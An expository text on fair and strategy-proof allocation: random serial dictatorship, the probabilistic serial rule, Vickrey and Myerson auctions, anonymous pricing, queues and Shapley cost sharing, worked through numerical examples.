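Random serial dictatorship can give everybody worse chances than necessary. The standard example, from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, has four agents and four offices. Ada and Ben rank them a, b, c, d, while Cleo and Dan rank them b, a, d, c.

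Ada gets a if she chooses first, or second after Cleo or Dan, which has probability 1/4 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. She gets b if she chooses second after Ben, which has probability 1/12. The first two people always take a and b, so by the same reasoning she gets c with probability 5/12 and d with probability 1/12.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proposed the probabilistic serial rule instead. It works as if the agents ate the offices, all at the same speed, each starting with their favourite and moving to the best one left whenever theirs runs out. The fraction of an office that an agent eats is their probability of getting it. Here Ada and Ben finish a just as Cleo and Dan finish b. Ada and Ben then eat c, and the other two eat d.

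| Ada's and Ben's chances | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Probabilistic serial rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The probabilistic serial rule gives each of them a better chance of their favourite, the same chance of one of their top two, and no risk of their last choice. Cleo and Dan gain in the same way. A lottery is ordinally efficient if no other lottery improves on it in this sense for somebody without making anybody worse off. The probabilistic serial rule always produces a lottery that is ordinally efficient and envy-free.

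The probabilistic serial rule is not strategy-proof. Suppose there are three offices, Ada and Ben rank them a, b, c, and Cleo ranks them b, c, a. If Ada reports honestly, she gets a with probability 1/2, b with 1/6 and c with 1/3. If she reports b, a, c instead, she gets a with probability 1/4, b with 1/2 and c with 1/4. If she values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, the lie raises her expected value from 0.65 to 0.70. Only Ben takes shares of a at first, so half of it is left when b runs out and Ada turns to a.

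Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no strategy-proof and ordinally efficient rule gives agents with the same ranking the same chances. Mennle and Seuken (2016) showed that this remains true even if strategy-proofness is weakened to the requirement that an agent who swaps two neighbouring objects in their ranking doesn't change their chances of getting any other object.

Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, had already proved an impossibility for rules that ask agents for utilities as well as rankings. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all rank the offices a, b, c and value a at 1 and c at 0, but Ada and Ben value b at 0.8 and Cleo values it at only 0.2. With equal chances of every office, Ada and Ben expect 0.6 each and Cleo expects 0.4. If Cleo instead gets a or c with equal chances, and Ada and Ben each get a quarter chance of a,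 a half chance of b and a quarter chance of c, they expect 0.65 each and she expects 0.5. A rule that uses only rankings cannot identify this improvement, because all three agents rank the offices the same way. Zhou showed that for three or more agents, no strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally can always find such improvements, even if it asks for utilities. His theorem covers rules that use more information than those of Bogomolnaia and Moulin, but it also requires a stronger form of efficiency.

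Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof for individuals but not for groups. In the four-agent example, suppose Ada and Ben both claim to rank a, c, b, d, and Cleo and Dan both claim to rank b, d, a, c. Whichever of Ada and Ben chooses earlier then takes a and the other takes c. Cleo and Dan divide b and d in the same way, so all four get the better chances in the lower row of the table. *Fairness and group-strategyproofness clash in assignment problems* (2016) proves that groups can sometimes gain by lying together under any ex post efficient lottery that treats equals equally.

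The rule can also cause envy. If Ada ranks a, b, c, Ben ranks a, c, b and Cleo ranks b, a, c, Ada has a 2/3 chance of getting one of her top two offices, but would have a 5/6 chance with Cleo's probabilities. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (2026) bounds such envy by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

### Whether other rules have the same properties

For three agents and three offices, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that random serial dictatorship is the only ex post efficient and strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally. Whether this held for larger numbers remained open for two decades. Brandt and colleagues reduced a slightly stronger conjecture to computing the rank of a very large matrix. Earlier versions of their paper reported a computer proof for up to five agents, but they came to doubt the program and withdrew the claim. Basteck and Ehlers then constructed a different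 rule with the same three properties for any market with at least five agents and five offices.

In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) settled all the remaining cases, assuming that everyone prefers any office to none.

| Number of agents | 2 offices | 3 offices | 4 offices | 5 or more offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
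| 2 or 3 | unique | unique | unique | unique |
| 4 | not unique | not unique | unique | not unique |
| 5 or more | not unique | not unique | not unique | not unique |

The four-by-four case gives another proof of the impossibility theorem for that size. Ordinal efficiency implies ex post efficiency, so only random serial dictatorship could meet all the conditions, and it is not ordinally efficient in the example of Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan.

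Two offices, a and b, are enough to show where the freedom comes from. When all n agents submit the same ranking, equal treatment gives each a 2/n chance of getting an office. Agents cannot change their own chance of getting an office by reversing their ranking, since otherwise one of the two reports would be a profitable lie. With equal treatment, it follows that everyone has a 2/n chance at every profile, and only the division between a and b remains open. If just one agent prefers b, efficiency settles this too, because she must get b whenever she gets an office. This argument covers every disagreement among three agents, but not a profile where two of four agents prefer a and two prefer b.

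Suppose Ada and Ben prefer a, and Cleo and Dan prefer b. Under random serial dictatorship, each gets their favourite with probability 5/12 and the other office with probability 1/12. The committee could instead draw lots between Ada and Ben for a and between Cleo and Dan for b, and use random serial dictatorship whenever preferences are not evenly split. Each of the four would then get their favourite with probability 1/2. This rule has the same three properties, is anonymous and neutral, and is never worse for anyone. Ben Zaquen and Holzman extend the finding to all cases with at least two offices and at least two more agents than offices. Where offices are this scarce, strategy-proofness is a poor reason to prefer random serial dictatorship, because a better rule is also strategy-proof.

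When two of four people prefer a and the other two prefer another object, the probability of getting one's favourite can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Equal treatment lets the rule set this probability separately for each of the six pairs who might prefer a. For example, the rule could use 1/2 if the pair is Ada and Ben and 5/12 for any other pair. Ada then has a better chance of getting a when Ben shares her taste than when Cleo does, even though people with matching reports always have the same chances. Anonymity requires the same probability for all six pairs.

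| Number of agents | Free parameters with equal treatment | With anonymity | With anonymity and neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,002 | 7 | 4 |

Equal treatment of equals, which worked as well as anonymity for dividing hours, is therefore much weaker than anonymity here, and even anonymity does not single out one rule. Brandt and colleagues argue that anonymity makes sense in assignment problems only together with neutrality. Their reason applies if each complete assignment is treated as an alternative in a vote, because exchanging reports then requires renaming the alternatives too. If anonymity only requires that agents who exchange reports also exchange their chances of receiving each object, it is a separate condition from neutrality, and the table shows what it excludes.

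### Stronger conditions that single out the lottery

To recover uniqueness, one has to strengthen strategy-proofness. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, uses probabilistic monotonicity. Under this condition, the probability of a complete assignment must not fall when reports change, as long as no agent moves an office from below the one they receive in that assignment to above it. For any number of agents, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies probabilistic monotonicity, ex post efficiency and equal treatment.

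The better rule for two offices violates it. Consider the assignment that gives a to Ada, b to Dan and nothing to Ben and Cleo. With an even split, its probability is 1/4. If Cleo comes to prefer a, three people want a, and the probability falls to 1/6, even though Cleo gets nothing under this assignment and ranks that below both offices before and after the change. Under random serial dictatorship the probability is 1/6 in both cases, because the assignment arises exactly when Ada and Dan choose first and second, in either order.

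It is not obvious why a committee should insist on this condition. It keeps the chances of complete assignments steady, but the members care about their own chances, which the better rule improves. A more practical argument for random serial dictatorship is its simplicity. Basteck reports Pycia and Troyan's theorem that it is the only symmetric and efficient rule under which honesty is obviously the best choice. When Ada's turn comes, she sees which offices are left, and it is clear that she should take the one she wants most.

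People may also refuse some of the offices, and then a strategy-proof lottery has to waste some. Suppose there are three offices, a, b and c. Ada accepts a or, failing that, c. Ben accepts b or, failing that, c. Cleo and Dan accept b or, failing that, a. Under random serial dictatorship, c stays empty if Ada and Ben both choose before the other two, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders, or with probability 1/6. Ada gets no office in 4 other orders, those in which she chooses last and Ben does not choose first, so this also has probability 1/6. The lottery is wasteful because c is sometimes left empty and Ada, who would accept it, sometimes gets nothing.

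Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, prove that every ex post efficient and strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally has a profile at which some agent gets no office with probability at least 1/6, while an office that the agent would accept stays empty with probability at least 1/6. With four agents or three offices, random serial dictatorship never does worse than these 1/6 bounds.

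## Auctions, prices and shared costs

If the committee can charge for an office, it can treat Ada and Ben alike without drawing lots. Payments make it possible to satisfy anonymity in welfare, which requires that agents who swap valuations also swap net gains. This condition can replace efficiency as an assumption in the theorem about the Vickrey auction, but imposing it can cost a seller money.

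### The Vickrey auction

Suppose a government sells identical licences and each agent wants at most one. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid. If Ada bids 7, Ben 5 and Cleo 2 for two licences, Ada and Ben pay 2 each. If there is only one licence, Ada pays 5. Bidders cannot gain by lying, because their bids affect whether they win but not what they pay if they do.

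The usual characterisation, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1979 work, is that only the Vickrey auction is efficient and strategy-proof and never leaves anyone worse off for taking part. Ashlagi and Serizawa also assume that the government never pays the bidders, so losers pay nothing. The rest of the proof concerns the winner's price. With one licence and the bids above, efficiency gives the licence to Ada.

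- Suppose she pays 6. With a value of 5.5 she would still win, and would pay at most 5.5. So with a value of 7 she would gain by reporting 5.5.
- Suppose she pays 4. With a value of 4.5 she would lose to Ben. She could then claim a value of 7, get the licence for 4 and gain 0.5.

Only a price of 5 leaves no profitable lie.

### Anonymity in place of efficiency

Ashlagi and Serizawa's theorem replaces efficiency with anonymity in welfare. Any rule that is strategy-proof and anonymous in welfare, and never leaves anyone worse off for taking part, must give the licences to the agents who value them most, so by the characterisation above it must be the Vickrey auction.

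When two bidders compete for one licence, the key step in the proof uses a profile where both value it equally. Suppose Ada values the licence at 3 and Ben at 5, but Ada gets it. She pays at most 3, since paying more would leave her worse off than not taking part.

1. Let Ada's value rise to 5. She still gets the licence at the same price, since otherwise one of her two reports would be a profitable lie. She now gains at least 2.
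2. Ben also has a value of 5, so swapping their valuations changes nothing, and anonymity in welfare requires their gains to be equal.
3. But Ben has no licence and receives no money, so he gains nothing. This is a contradiction.

The argument works for any number of bidders and uses only equal treatment of equals, so this weaker condition is enough for one licence, but not for several. Suppose there are two licences, and Ada, Ben and Cleo value one at 3, 4 and 5, but Cleo goes without. If her value falls to 4, she still gets nothing. Ben also has a value of 4, so he must gain nothing too, which means he pays 4 for his licence. If Ben's value then rises to 5, he keeps the licence at a price of 4 and gains 1. Ben and Cleo have now swapped their original valuations, so anonymity requires Ben to gain what Cleo gained with a value of 5, which was nothing. Equal treatment of equals does not require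 this, because it only compares agents with the same valuation in the same profile.

Mukherjee (2014), in *Fair and group strategy-proof good allocation with money*, strengthened the theorem by showing that anonymity in welfare and strategy-proofness imply that the highest bidders win even when the rule is allowed to pay losers or charge people for taking part.

### Rules that favour one bidder

Without anonymity, Ashlagi and Serizawa's other conditions allow a posted price. In their example, one bidder can buy the licence for 1, and if that bidder values it at less than 1, the other gets it for free. No bidder can gain by lying or lose by taking part, but the rule is inefficient. If Ada is offered the licence and values it at 2, she gets it even if Ben values it at 100.

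All the remaining rules for two bidders and one licence have the following form. Ben's bid b determines a price for Ada. She gets the licence if her value is above this price, and otherwise Ben gets it. The price must never fall as b rises, or Ben could lose the licence by bidding more. If Ben wins, he pays the lowest bid with which he would still have won. Every rule of this form is strategy-proof.

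| Rule | Ada's price | Ada's value 7, Ben's 5 | Ada's value 5, Ben's 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey auction | b | Ada wins, pays 5 | Ben wins, pays 5 |
| Posted price for Ada | 6 | Ada wins, pays 6 | Ben wins, pays 0 |
| Head start of 3 for Ada | b − 3, or 0 if b is below 3 | Ada wins, pays 2 | Ada wins, pays 4 |
| Licence reserved for Ada | 0 | Ada wins, pays 0 | Ada wins, pays 0 |

Anonymity excludes every formula except the one in the top row.

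### When the seller may keep a licence

Ashlagi and Serizawa assume that the government always hands out every licence. This rules out a second-price auction with a reserve price, a minimum that the winner must pay, which meets all their other conditions but is inefficient. If the reserve is 6 and Ada and Ben value the licence at 5 and 3, nobody gets it. The two-bidder argument above does not depend on the assumption, so a lower bidder still cannot beat a higher one, and the only inefficiency that anonymity permits with one licence is leaving it unsold.

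Basu and Mukherjee (2018), in *Characterization of Vickrey auction with reserve price for multiple objects*, show when the reserve must be a single fixed number. For one licence, they require strategy-proofness, anonymity in welfare and three further conditions:

- Any bidder can win by bidding high enough.
- A bidder with a value of zero ends up with a gain of zero.
- Nobody can change whether another bidder gets the licence without changing whether they get it themselves.

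Without the last condition, the reserve could depend on the losing bids. In one of their examples, a bidder faces a reserve of 20 if somebody else bids more than 10, and no reserve otherwise. With values of 15, 8 and 7, the highest bidder gets the licence for 8. If the second bidder raises their bid from 8 to 11, nobody gets it, so a losing bidder can block the sale even though the rule is anonymous.

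If the rule need not be anonymous, different agents may have different reserve prices. Basu and Mukherjee cite a theorem by Klaus and Nichifor that leads to a fixed order of agents, each with their own reserve price. Such rules combine the posted price above with the serial dictatorships used for offices.

### Places in a queue

Places in a queue differ in value, unlike identical licences. In *Strategy-Proof and Anonymous Rule in Queueing Problems*, Hashimoto and Saitoh (2008) consider agents who each need an hour of the same service and lose a fixed amount for every hour they wait. A rule chooses the order and may also move money between the agents, but it cannot hand out more than it collects. They prove that any rule that is strategy-proof and anonymous in welfare serves the agents with the highest waiting costs first.

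The proof for two agents resembles the one for licences. Suppose waiting costs Ada 6 an hour and Ben 4, but Ben goes first and Ada receives a payment t, leaving her with a net t − 6.

1. Let Ada's cost fall to 4. She still goes second and receives t, so her position is t − 4. Ben now has the same cost, so his position must be t − 4 as well.
2. Let Ben's cost rise to 6. He still goes first with the same payment, so his position remains t − 4.
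3. Ada and Ben have now exchanged their original costs, so Ben's position should be the one Ada started with, t − 6. This is a contradiction.

Equal treatment of equals is not enough here. Suppose Ada always goes first, Ben second and Cleo third, and each person pays the total waiting costs of the other two. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report affects neither the order nor their own payment. If the hourly costs are 2, 4 and 6, waiting costs Ben 4 and Cleo 12, and each of the three loses 16. Everyone always loses the same amount, so the rule treats equals equally, even though it serves the most impatient person last in this example. If Ada and Cleo swap costs, each of the three loses only 8. With an hourly cost of 2, Ada therefore loses 16 but Cleo loses 8.

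If the payments must also add up to zero, only one anonymous and strategy-proof rule remains. For each pair of agents, the one who goes earlier pays the other's hourly cost, and the remaining agents split this payment equally. Suppose the hourly costs are 6 for Ada, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cleo. Ada pays 4 for going before Ben and 2 for going before Cleo, and receives the 2 that Ben pays for going before Cleo. On net, Ada pays 4, Ben pays nothing and Cleo receives 4. Including waiting costs, Ada and Ben are each 4 worse off, while Cleo's 4 exactly covers the cost of two hours of waiting.

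### Income effects and budgets

All these results assume quasi-linear preferences, under which an agent's gain is a fixed value minus the payment. This is unrealistic if a bidder who has just spent a large sum would value the same licence less. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, drop the assumption and let the objects differ. They characterise a rule that generalises the Vickrey auction. It sets the lowest prices at which every agent can have the object they like best at those prices, or nothing if they prefer that.

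Suppose the government sells one licence for the harbour and one for the park. Ada values them at 8 and 5, Ben at 7 and 6, and Cleo at 4 and 3. The prices must be at least 4 and 3 to stop Cleo from wanting a licence. At these prices, Ada prefers the harbour and Ben is indifferent between the two, so Ada pays 4 for the harbour and Ben pays 3 for the park.

Kazumura and colleagues prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule that treats equals equally, assigns every object, never pays the agents and never leaves anybody worse off for taking part. The proof doesn't need full anonymity, but agents must be allowed any preferences under which they like objects, dislike paying and could be compensated with money for going without an object.

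Allowing fewer preferences makes the theorem fail. Ashlagi and Serizawa conjectured that their result would extend to non-identical objects, but Kazumura and colleagues report that Tierney found other anonymous rules in 2016 for quasi-linear agents who each want one object. Allowing more preferences leaves fewer strategy-proof rules, because each rule must make more lies unprofitable. But a wide range of preferences does not always suffice. According to the same paper, Adachi showed in 2014 that even anonymity does not single out the rule for identical objects when preferences need not be quasi-linear.

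Sakai's *An equity characterization of second price auctions* (2013) derives the second-price auction from a condition weaker than equal treatment, in the case where the seller has one object and must always sell it. The condition requires only that a loser with the same preferences as the winner should not want to change places with the winner.

Budgets can force a rule that treats equals equally to leave the object unsold. Suppose Ada and Ben have identical preferences, each has only 10 to spend, and each would rather have the licence and no money left than keep the 10. Whoever gets the licence pays at most 10 and is better off than the other, who gets nothing. A rule that treats equals equally and does not compensate losers must therefore give it to neither. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki (2024), in *Strategy-proof allocation problem with hard budget constraints and income effects*,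 characterise the strategy-proof rules for this case. These rules work like a Vickrey auction with bids capped at each bidder's budget and a reserve price for each bidder that depends on the others' reports. I find leaving the licence unsold a serious drawback of equal treatment without lotteries, since tossing a coin for it at a price of 10 would give both bidders a better prospect.

### The auction that earns the most

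A seller who wants revenue may have good reason to treat bidders differently. Suppose the seller of one licence knows that Ada's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and Ben's, independently, anywhere between 0 and 2. Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 which auction earns the most on average.

Under a strategy-proof rule, Ben's bid sets the price t that Ada pays if she wins, and she wins when her value is above t. The average of 2v − 1 for v between t and 1 is exactly t. So the seller's average revenue from Ada equals the average of 2v − 1, counted as zero when she loses. For Ben the corresponding quantity is 2v − 2, whose average between t and 2 is also t. Myerson called these quantities virtual values. In general, the virtual value of v is v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f is the density.

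The seller's average revenue is therefore the average virtual value of the winner. The best rule gives the licence to the bidder with the higher virtual value, or to nobody if both are negative. If Ada's value is a and Ben's is b, the rule is as follows.

- Ada can win only if 2a − 1 is at least 0, so her reserve price is 0.5. Ben's is 1.
- If both meet their reserves, Ada wins when 2a − 1 exceeds 2b − 2, which means that a exceeds b − 0.5. She can therefore beat a value that is higher than hers by up to 0.5.
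- The winner pays the lowest value with which they would still have won.

If Ada's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 1.2, Ada wins and pays 0.7. If Ben's value is 1.4 instead, he wins and pays 1.3, whereas he would pay only 0.8 in a Vickrey auction, because this auction favours Ada, whose value is usually lower.

If Ada's and Ben's values came from the same distribution, their virtual values would follow the same formula, and the best auction would be a second-price auction with a common reserve. Anonymity costs the seller money only because the seller knows in advance that the two distributions differ.

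### One price for everybody

To compute the revenue lost to anonymity in this example, we first find the best anonymous, strategy-proof auction without lotteries. Such an auction uses the same formula for both bidders' prices, and a bidder's price can't be below the other's bid, since both would then win when their values were equal. When the other's bid is at most 1, a price p contributes p(1 − p)/2 to expected revenue from Ada and p(1 − p/2) from Ben. The sum is 3p/2 − p², which is highest at p = 0.75. The best price is therefore 0.75 or the other's bid, whichever is higher, so the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve of 0.75.

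| Way of selling | Average revenue | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction | 0.646 | 100% |
| Second-price auction, common reserve of 0.75 | 0.557 | 86% |
| One posted price of 0.82 | 0.544 | 84% |
| Vickrey auction without a reserve | 0.417 | 65% |

With a posted price, the first agent to arrive who is willing to pay it gets the licence. Everyone faces the same price, but if more than one agent is willing to pay it, the result depends on who arrives first. The mechanism is anonymous only if the order of arrival is random.

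For other distributions, a reserve that varies with the losing bids can earn more than any fixed one, because the losing bids may indicate who the highest bidder is. *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions* (Chen and Knyazev, 2017) shows that a second-price auction with such a reserve earns the most among rules that do not discriminate. Sellers who give up strategy-proofness can earn even more, because they can discriminate almost freely using formats that treat all bids alike, as *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* (Deb and Pai, 2017) shows.

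The loss from a single price can be much larger than in the table. Suppose Ada is certain to value the licence at 1, while Ben has a 1 per cent chance of valuing it at 100 and otherwise values it at nothing. The seller can offer it to Ben for 100 and, if he refuses, to Ada for 1, which earns 1.99 on average. A single price offered to both earns at most 1 on average, and so does a second-price auction with a common reserve.

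Two papers bound the revenue lost by using a single price, for any number of bidders. Both assume regularity, which means that each bidder's virtual value never falls as their value rises. Ben's distribution in the last example violates this condition, but a smoother version that meets it gives almost the same ratio. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (Alaei, Hartline and colleagues, 2015) proves that the best single price always earns at least 1/e of the highest possible revenue, or about 37 per cent. *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2018) raises this guarantee to 1/2.62, or about 38 per cent, and shows that no higher guarantee is possible.

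A second-price auction with the best common reserve earns at least as much as the best single price, because competition can push the price above the reserve. For two bidders, Alaei and colleagues showed that this auction guarantees exactly half of the highest possible revenue. For more bidders, it guarantees at least 1/2.62 of that revenue, and in the worst example known in 2018 it earned 1/2.15. Without regularity, a single price may earn as little as 1/n of the highest possible revenue from n bidders.

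These guarantees are for the worst case, in which the seller knows a great deal about each bidder. A seller with only a rough idea of who values the licence more would lose less from charging everyone the same price, and could lose money by setting individual reserve prices wrongly.

### Sharing a cost

Groups also have to divide shared costs. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo live along a private road with three sections, and each section costs 6 to repair. Ada uses only the first section, Ben uses the first two and Cleo uses all three. The best-known way to divide the total cost of 18 is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which groups of players can cooperate.

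Under the Shapley value, each agent pays the cost they add when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. If Ada joins first, then Ben, then Cleo, each adds one section and pays 6. If Cleo joins first, she pays for the whole road and the others pay nothing. The averages over the six orders are 2 for Ada, 5 for Ben and 11 for Cleo.

Four conditions single out this division:

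- The shares add up to the total cost.
- Agents who never add to the cost of any group pay nothing.
- Dividing two costs separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing them together (additivity).
- Two agents who add the same amount to the cost of every group that contains neither of them pay the same (symmetry).

Additivity means that the cost of each section of the road can be divided separately. Those who do not use a section pay nothing towards it, and its users are interchangeable, so they must pay equally by symmetry. Ada, Ben and Cleo therefore each pay a third of the first section, Ben and Cleo each pay half of the second, and Cleo pays for all of the third. The same argument covers every other cost function, because one can always write it as a sum of such sections, some of which may need negative costs.

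Like equal treatment of equals, the symmetry axiom applies only to agents in the same position. Additivity extends its effect to the other agents, as strategy-proofness did in the division of hours.

The Shapley value also gives a rule for queues, which Maniquet proposed in 2003, according to Hashimoto and Saitoh. In each pair of agents, the one with the lower hourly cost waits an hour for the other, and the two split the cost of that hour equally. If Ada, Ben and Cleo have hourly costs of 6, 4 and 2, Ada and Ben each bear 3 and Cleo bears 2. The payments add up to zero and the rule is anonymous in welfare, so by the theorem on queues it cannot be strategy-proof. For example, Ben waits an hour, which costs him 4, and receives 1. If he claimed a cost just below 6, he would receive almost 2 for the same wait.

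### Shares without symmetry

Suppose we drop symmetry but keep the other conditions, and also require that multiplying all costs by a number multiplies the shares by the same number. Each group of users may then have its own fixed proportions for dividing the cost of the sections that only its members use. For three agents this leaves five free numbers, one for each of the three pairs and two for the group of three.

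In 1988 Robert Weber added the condition that nobody receives money if adding people to a group never lowers its cost. He proved that the only rules left are the random-order values. These charge each person the cost they add when they arrive, averaged over the possible orders of arrival, which may have any probabilities. The Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely.

Weighted Shapley values, which Shapley also considered, need only one weight per agent. In the cost version, the users of a section split its cost in proportion to their weights. The table compares four rules, first for the road as described and then with Ada and Cleo's houses exchanged. Shares are listed in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo.

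| Rule | Original houses | Ada and Cleo exchange houses |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2, 5, 11 | 11, 5, 2 |
| Weights of 1, 1 and 2 | 1.5, 3.5, 13 | 10.5, 4.5, 3 |
| Order Ada–Ben–Cleo or its reverse, with equal chances | 3, 3, 12 | 12, 3, 3 |
| Order Ada–Ben–Cleo only | 6, 6, 6 | 18, 0, 0 |

Under the rule in the third row, Ada and Cleo swap shares when they swap houses, but the rule still favours Ben, who is never first. If he and Ada swapped houses instead, he would pay nothing in the house where she paid 3. No weights can reproduce this rule, because Ben pays nothing towards the section that all three use, which would require a weight of zero, but he pays half of the section he shares with Cleo.

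There can be good reasons for unequal weights. Suppose Ada and Ben each have one car and Cleo's household has two. If each car counts as an agent, symmetry divides the cost of the first section equally among four cars, the second among three and the third between Cleo's two. Her household then pays 3 + 4 + 6 = 13, the same as its share if the three households are the agents, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. A rule that treats cars equally therefore treats households unequally, and the symmetry axiom does not determine whether cars or households should count as the agents.

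## When anonymity can be assumed at no cost

A seller with no reason to expect one bidder to value a licence more than another loses nothing on average by treating the bidders alike. The proof of this also works for many other problems, so theorists can often consider only anonymous mechanisms. But the proof relies on randomisation, and requiring deterministic mechanisms to be anonymous can make them perform much worse.

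### Averaging over relabellings

Take any rule f for n agents. Before running it, draw one of the n! relabellings σ with equal chances and apply f to the relabelled profile. The result is a new rule,

f̄(R) = (1/n!) × the sum of f(R∘σ) over all relabellings σ,

where adding outcomes means adding the probabilities of each alternative. Mennle and Seuken use this formula to make any random rule anonymous. If the agents exchange reports, the sum contains the same n! profiles in a different order, so the probabilities do not change.

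If f always follows Ada's ballot, f̄ follows one ballot drawn at random. If f lets people choose offices in a fixed order, f̄ is random serial dictatorship. When agents receive individual shares, the draw assigns each agent a role, and the agent receives whatever f gives that role, including any payment.

Anonymity therefore costs nothing if three premises hold:

1. Chance may help to decide the outcome.
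2. If a mechanism has the properties we want, so does every relabelled copy of it.
3. A random choice among mechanisms with these properties has them too.

### What averaging preserves

If f is strategy-proof, so is f̄. Ada cannot gain by lying in any role that the draw might give her, so she cannot gain on average. She could not gain even if she learned the result of the draw before reporting, a property that computer scientists call universal truthfulness. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if lying never helps on average, though it might help somebody who knew the draw. If f has only this weaker property, so does f̄.

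If f is ex post efficient, so is f̄, because every outcome of f̄ is an outcome of f under some assignment of roles, and efficiency does not depend on the agents' names.

An auction can be made anonymous without changing the seller's average revenue if the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. Every relabelling of a profile of values is then as likely as the profile itself, so all the relabelled copies of the auction earn the same on average. *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy* (2014) also applies the argument to correlated values, as long as relabelling the bidders leaves the seller's beliefs unchanged.

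The argument also works when only some bidders are alike. *On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (2011) randomises only over the relabellings that preserve the distribution of values. If Ada's and Ben's values come from one distribution and Cleo's from another, the seller can toss a coin to decide whether Ada and Ben swap roles, while Cleo keeps hers. The auction then treats Ada and Ben alike and earns as much on average as before.

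Some researchers train neural networks to design auctions. *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* (2022) shows that, if the bidders' values come from the same distribution, averaging a learned auction over all orderings of the bidders preserves its expected revenue without increasing bidders' expected gain from lying. Engineers can therefore build symmetry between bidders into the network.

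Averaging can even improve a mechanism's worst case. Suppose three members choose a site, and we judge each site by the share of members who rank it first. If Ada always decides, the worst case is that she wants the harbour and the other two want the park. The harbour's share is 1/3 and the park's is 2/3, so the shortfall is 1/3. If we draw a ballot at random instead, the park has a 2/3 chance at the same profile. The expected share is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, so the shortfall is only 1/9, the largest this lottery has at any profile.

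Mennle and Seuken prove that averaging never increases the worst shortfall or the most an agent can gain by lying, provided the measure of shortfall treats the agents alike. *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (2016) averages allocations and payments in the same way to preserve a lower bound on a seller's revenue.

### What averaging can destroy

The third premise fails for efficiency over lotteries, which requires that no other lottery be better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose four members have the following preferences over four sites.

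| Member | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | harbour or station | | park or market |
| Ben | park or market | | harbour or station |
| Cleo | harbour or market | park | station |
| Dan | park or station | harbour | market |

If the members take turns in a fixed order, each narrowing the list to their favourites among the remaining sites, the result is always efficient, even compared with lotteries. With a random order, the harbour and the park each win with probability 7/24, and the station and the market each win with probability 5/24. An even chance between the harbour and the park would be better, because every member would still have a one-half chance of a favourite, and Cleo and Dan would no longer have a 5/24 chance of getting their last choice.

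*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl et al., 2016) shows that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule is both strategy-proof and efficient over lotteries. This holds even if strategy-proofness forbids only lies that would help a voter under every utility function consistent with their ranking.

Protection against joint lies can disappear too, as it does when people choose offices in a random order instead of a fixed one.

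Revenue violates the second premise if the bidders' values come from different distributions, because relabelling the bidders can then change what an auction earns. Even so, an anonymous auction sometimes earns as much as any other. Suppose a seller can make unlimited copies of a recording and knows that Ada values a copy at 1 and Ben at 100. The seller can offer each of them a copy for 1 if the other bids 100, and for 100 if the other bids 1. The same rule applies to both bidders, and the seller earns the full 101. *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy* notes that the best anonymous auction also earns as much as Myerson's when the bidders' possible values do not overlap.

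### Auctions with unlimited copies

The first premise fails if the mechanism must be deterministic. Suppose n bidders each want one copy of a recording that costs nothing to copy, and each privately values it at either 1 or h. In a strategy-proof auction, each bidder's price depends only on the others' bids. We compare the auction's revenue with that of the best single price, chosen with full knowledge of the values. A price of 1 earns n, and a price of h earns h for each high bidder.

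The natural auction charges each bidder the price that would earn the most from the other bidders. If ten of 100 bidders have a value of 10 and the rest have a value of 1, a single price of 10 or of 1 earns 100.

- A high bidder faces nine other high bidders and 90 low ones. A price of 1 would earn 99 from them and a price of 10 only 90, so the high bidder pays 1.
- A low bidder faces ten high bidders and 89 other low ones. A price of 10 would earn 100 from them and a price of 1 only 99, so the low bidder faces a price of 10 and refuses.

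The auction earns 10 instead of 100. *Derandomization of Auctions* (Aggarwal, Fiat and colleagues, 2011) gives a version of a proof by Goldberg and others that every anonymous deterministic auction has a similar weakness.

1. Under anonymity, a bidder's price depends only on the number of high bidders among the others. Write p(k) for the price when there are k.
2. If p(0) is above 1, the auction earns nothing when everybody has a value of 1.
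3. If p(n − 1) is at most 1, the auction earns at most n when everybody has a value of h, although a price of h would earn hn.
4. Otherwise the price switches somewhere, so there is a k for which p(k − 1) is at most 1 and p(k) is above 1. Suppose exactly k bidders have the high value. Every low bidder faces p(k) and refuses, and every high bidder pays at most 1. The auction earns at most k, while a price of h would earn hk.

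The revenue at some profile is therefore at most 1/h of the maximum. With 100 bidders and h = 10, every switching point has a profile where the revenue falls at least 90 short of the maximum.

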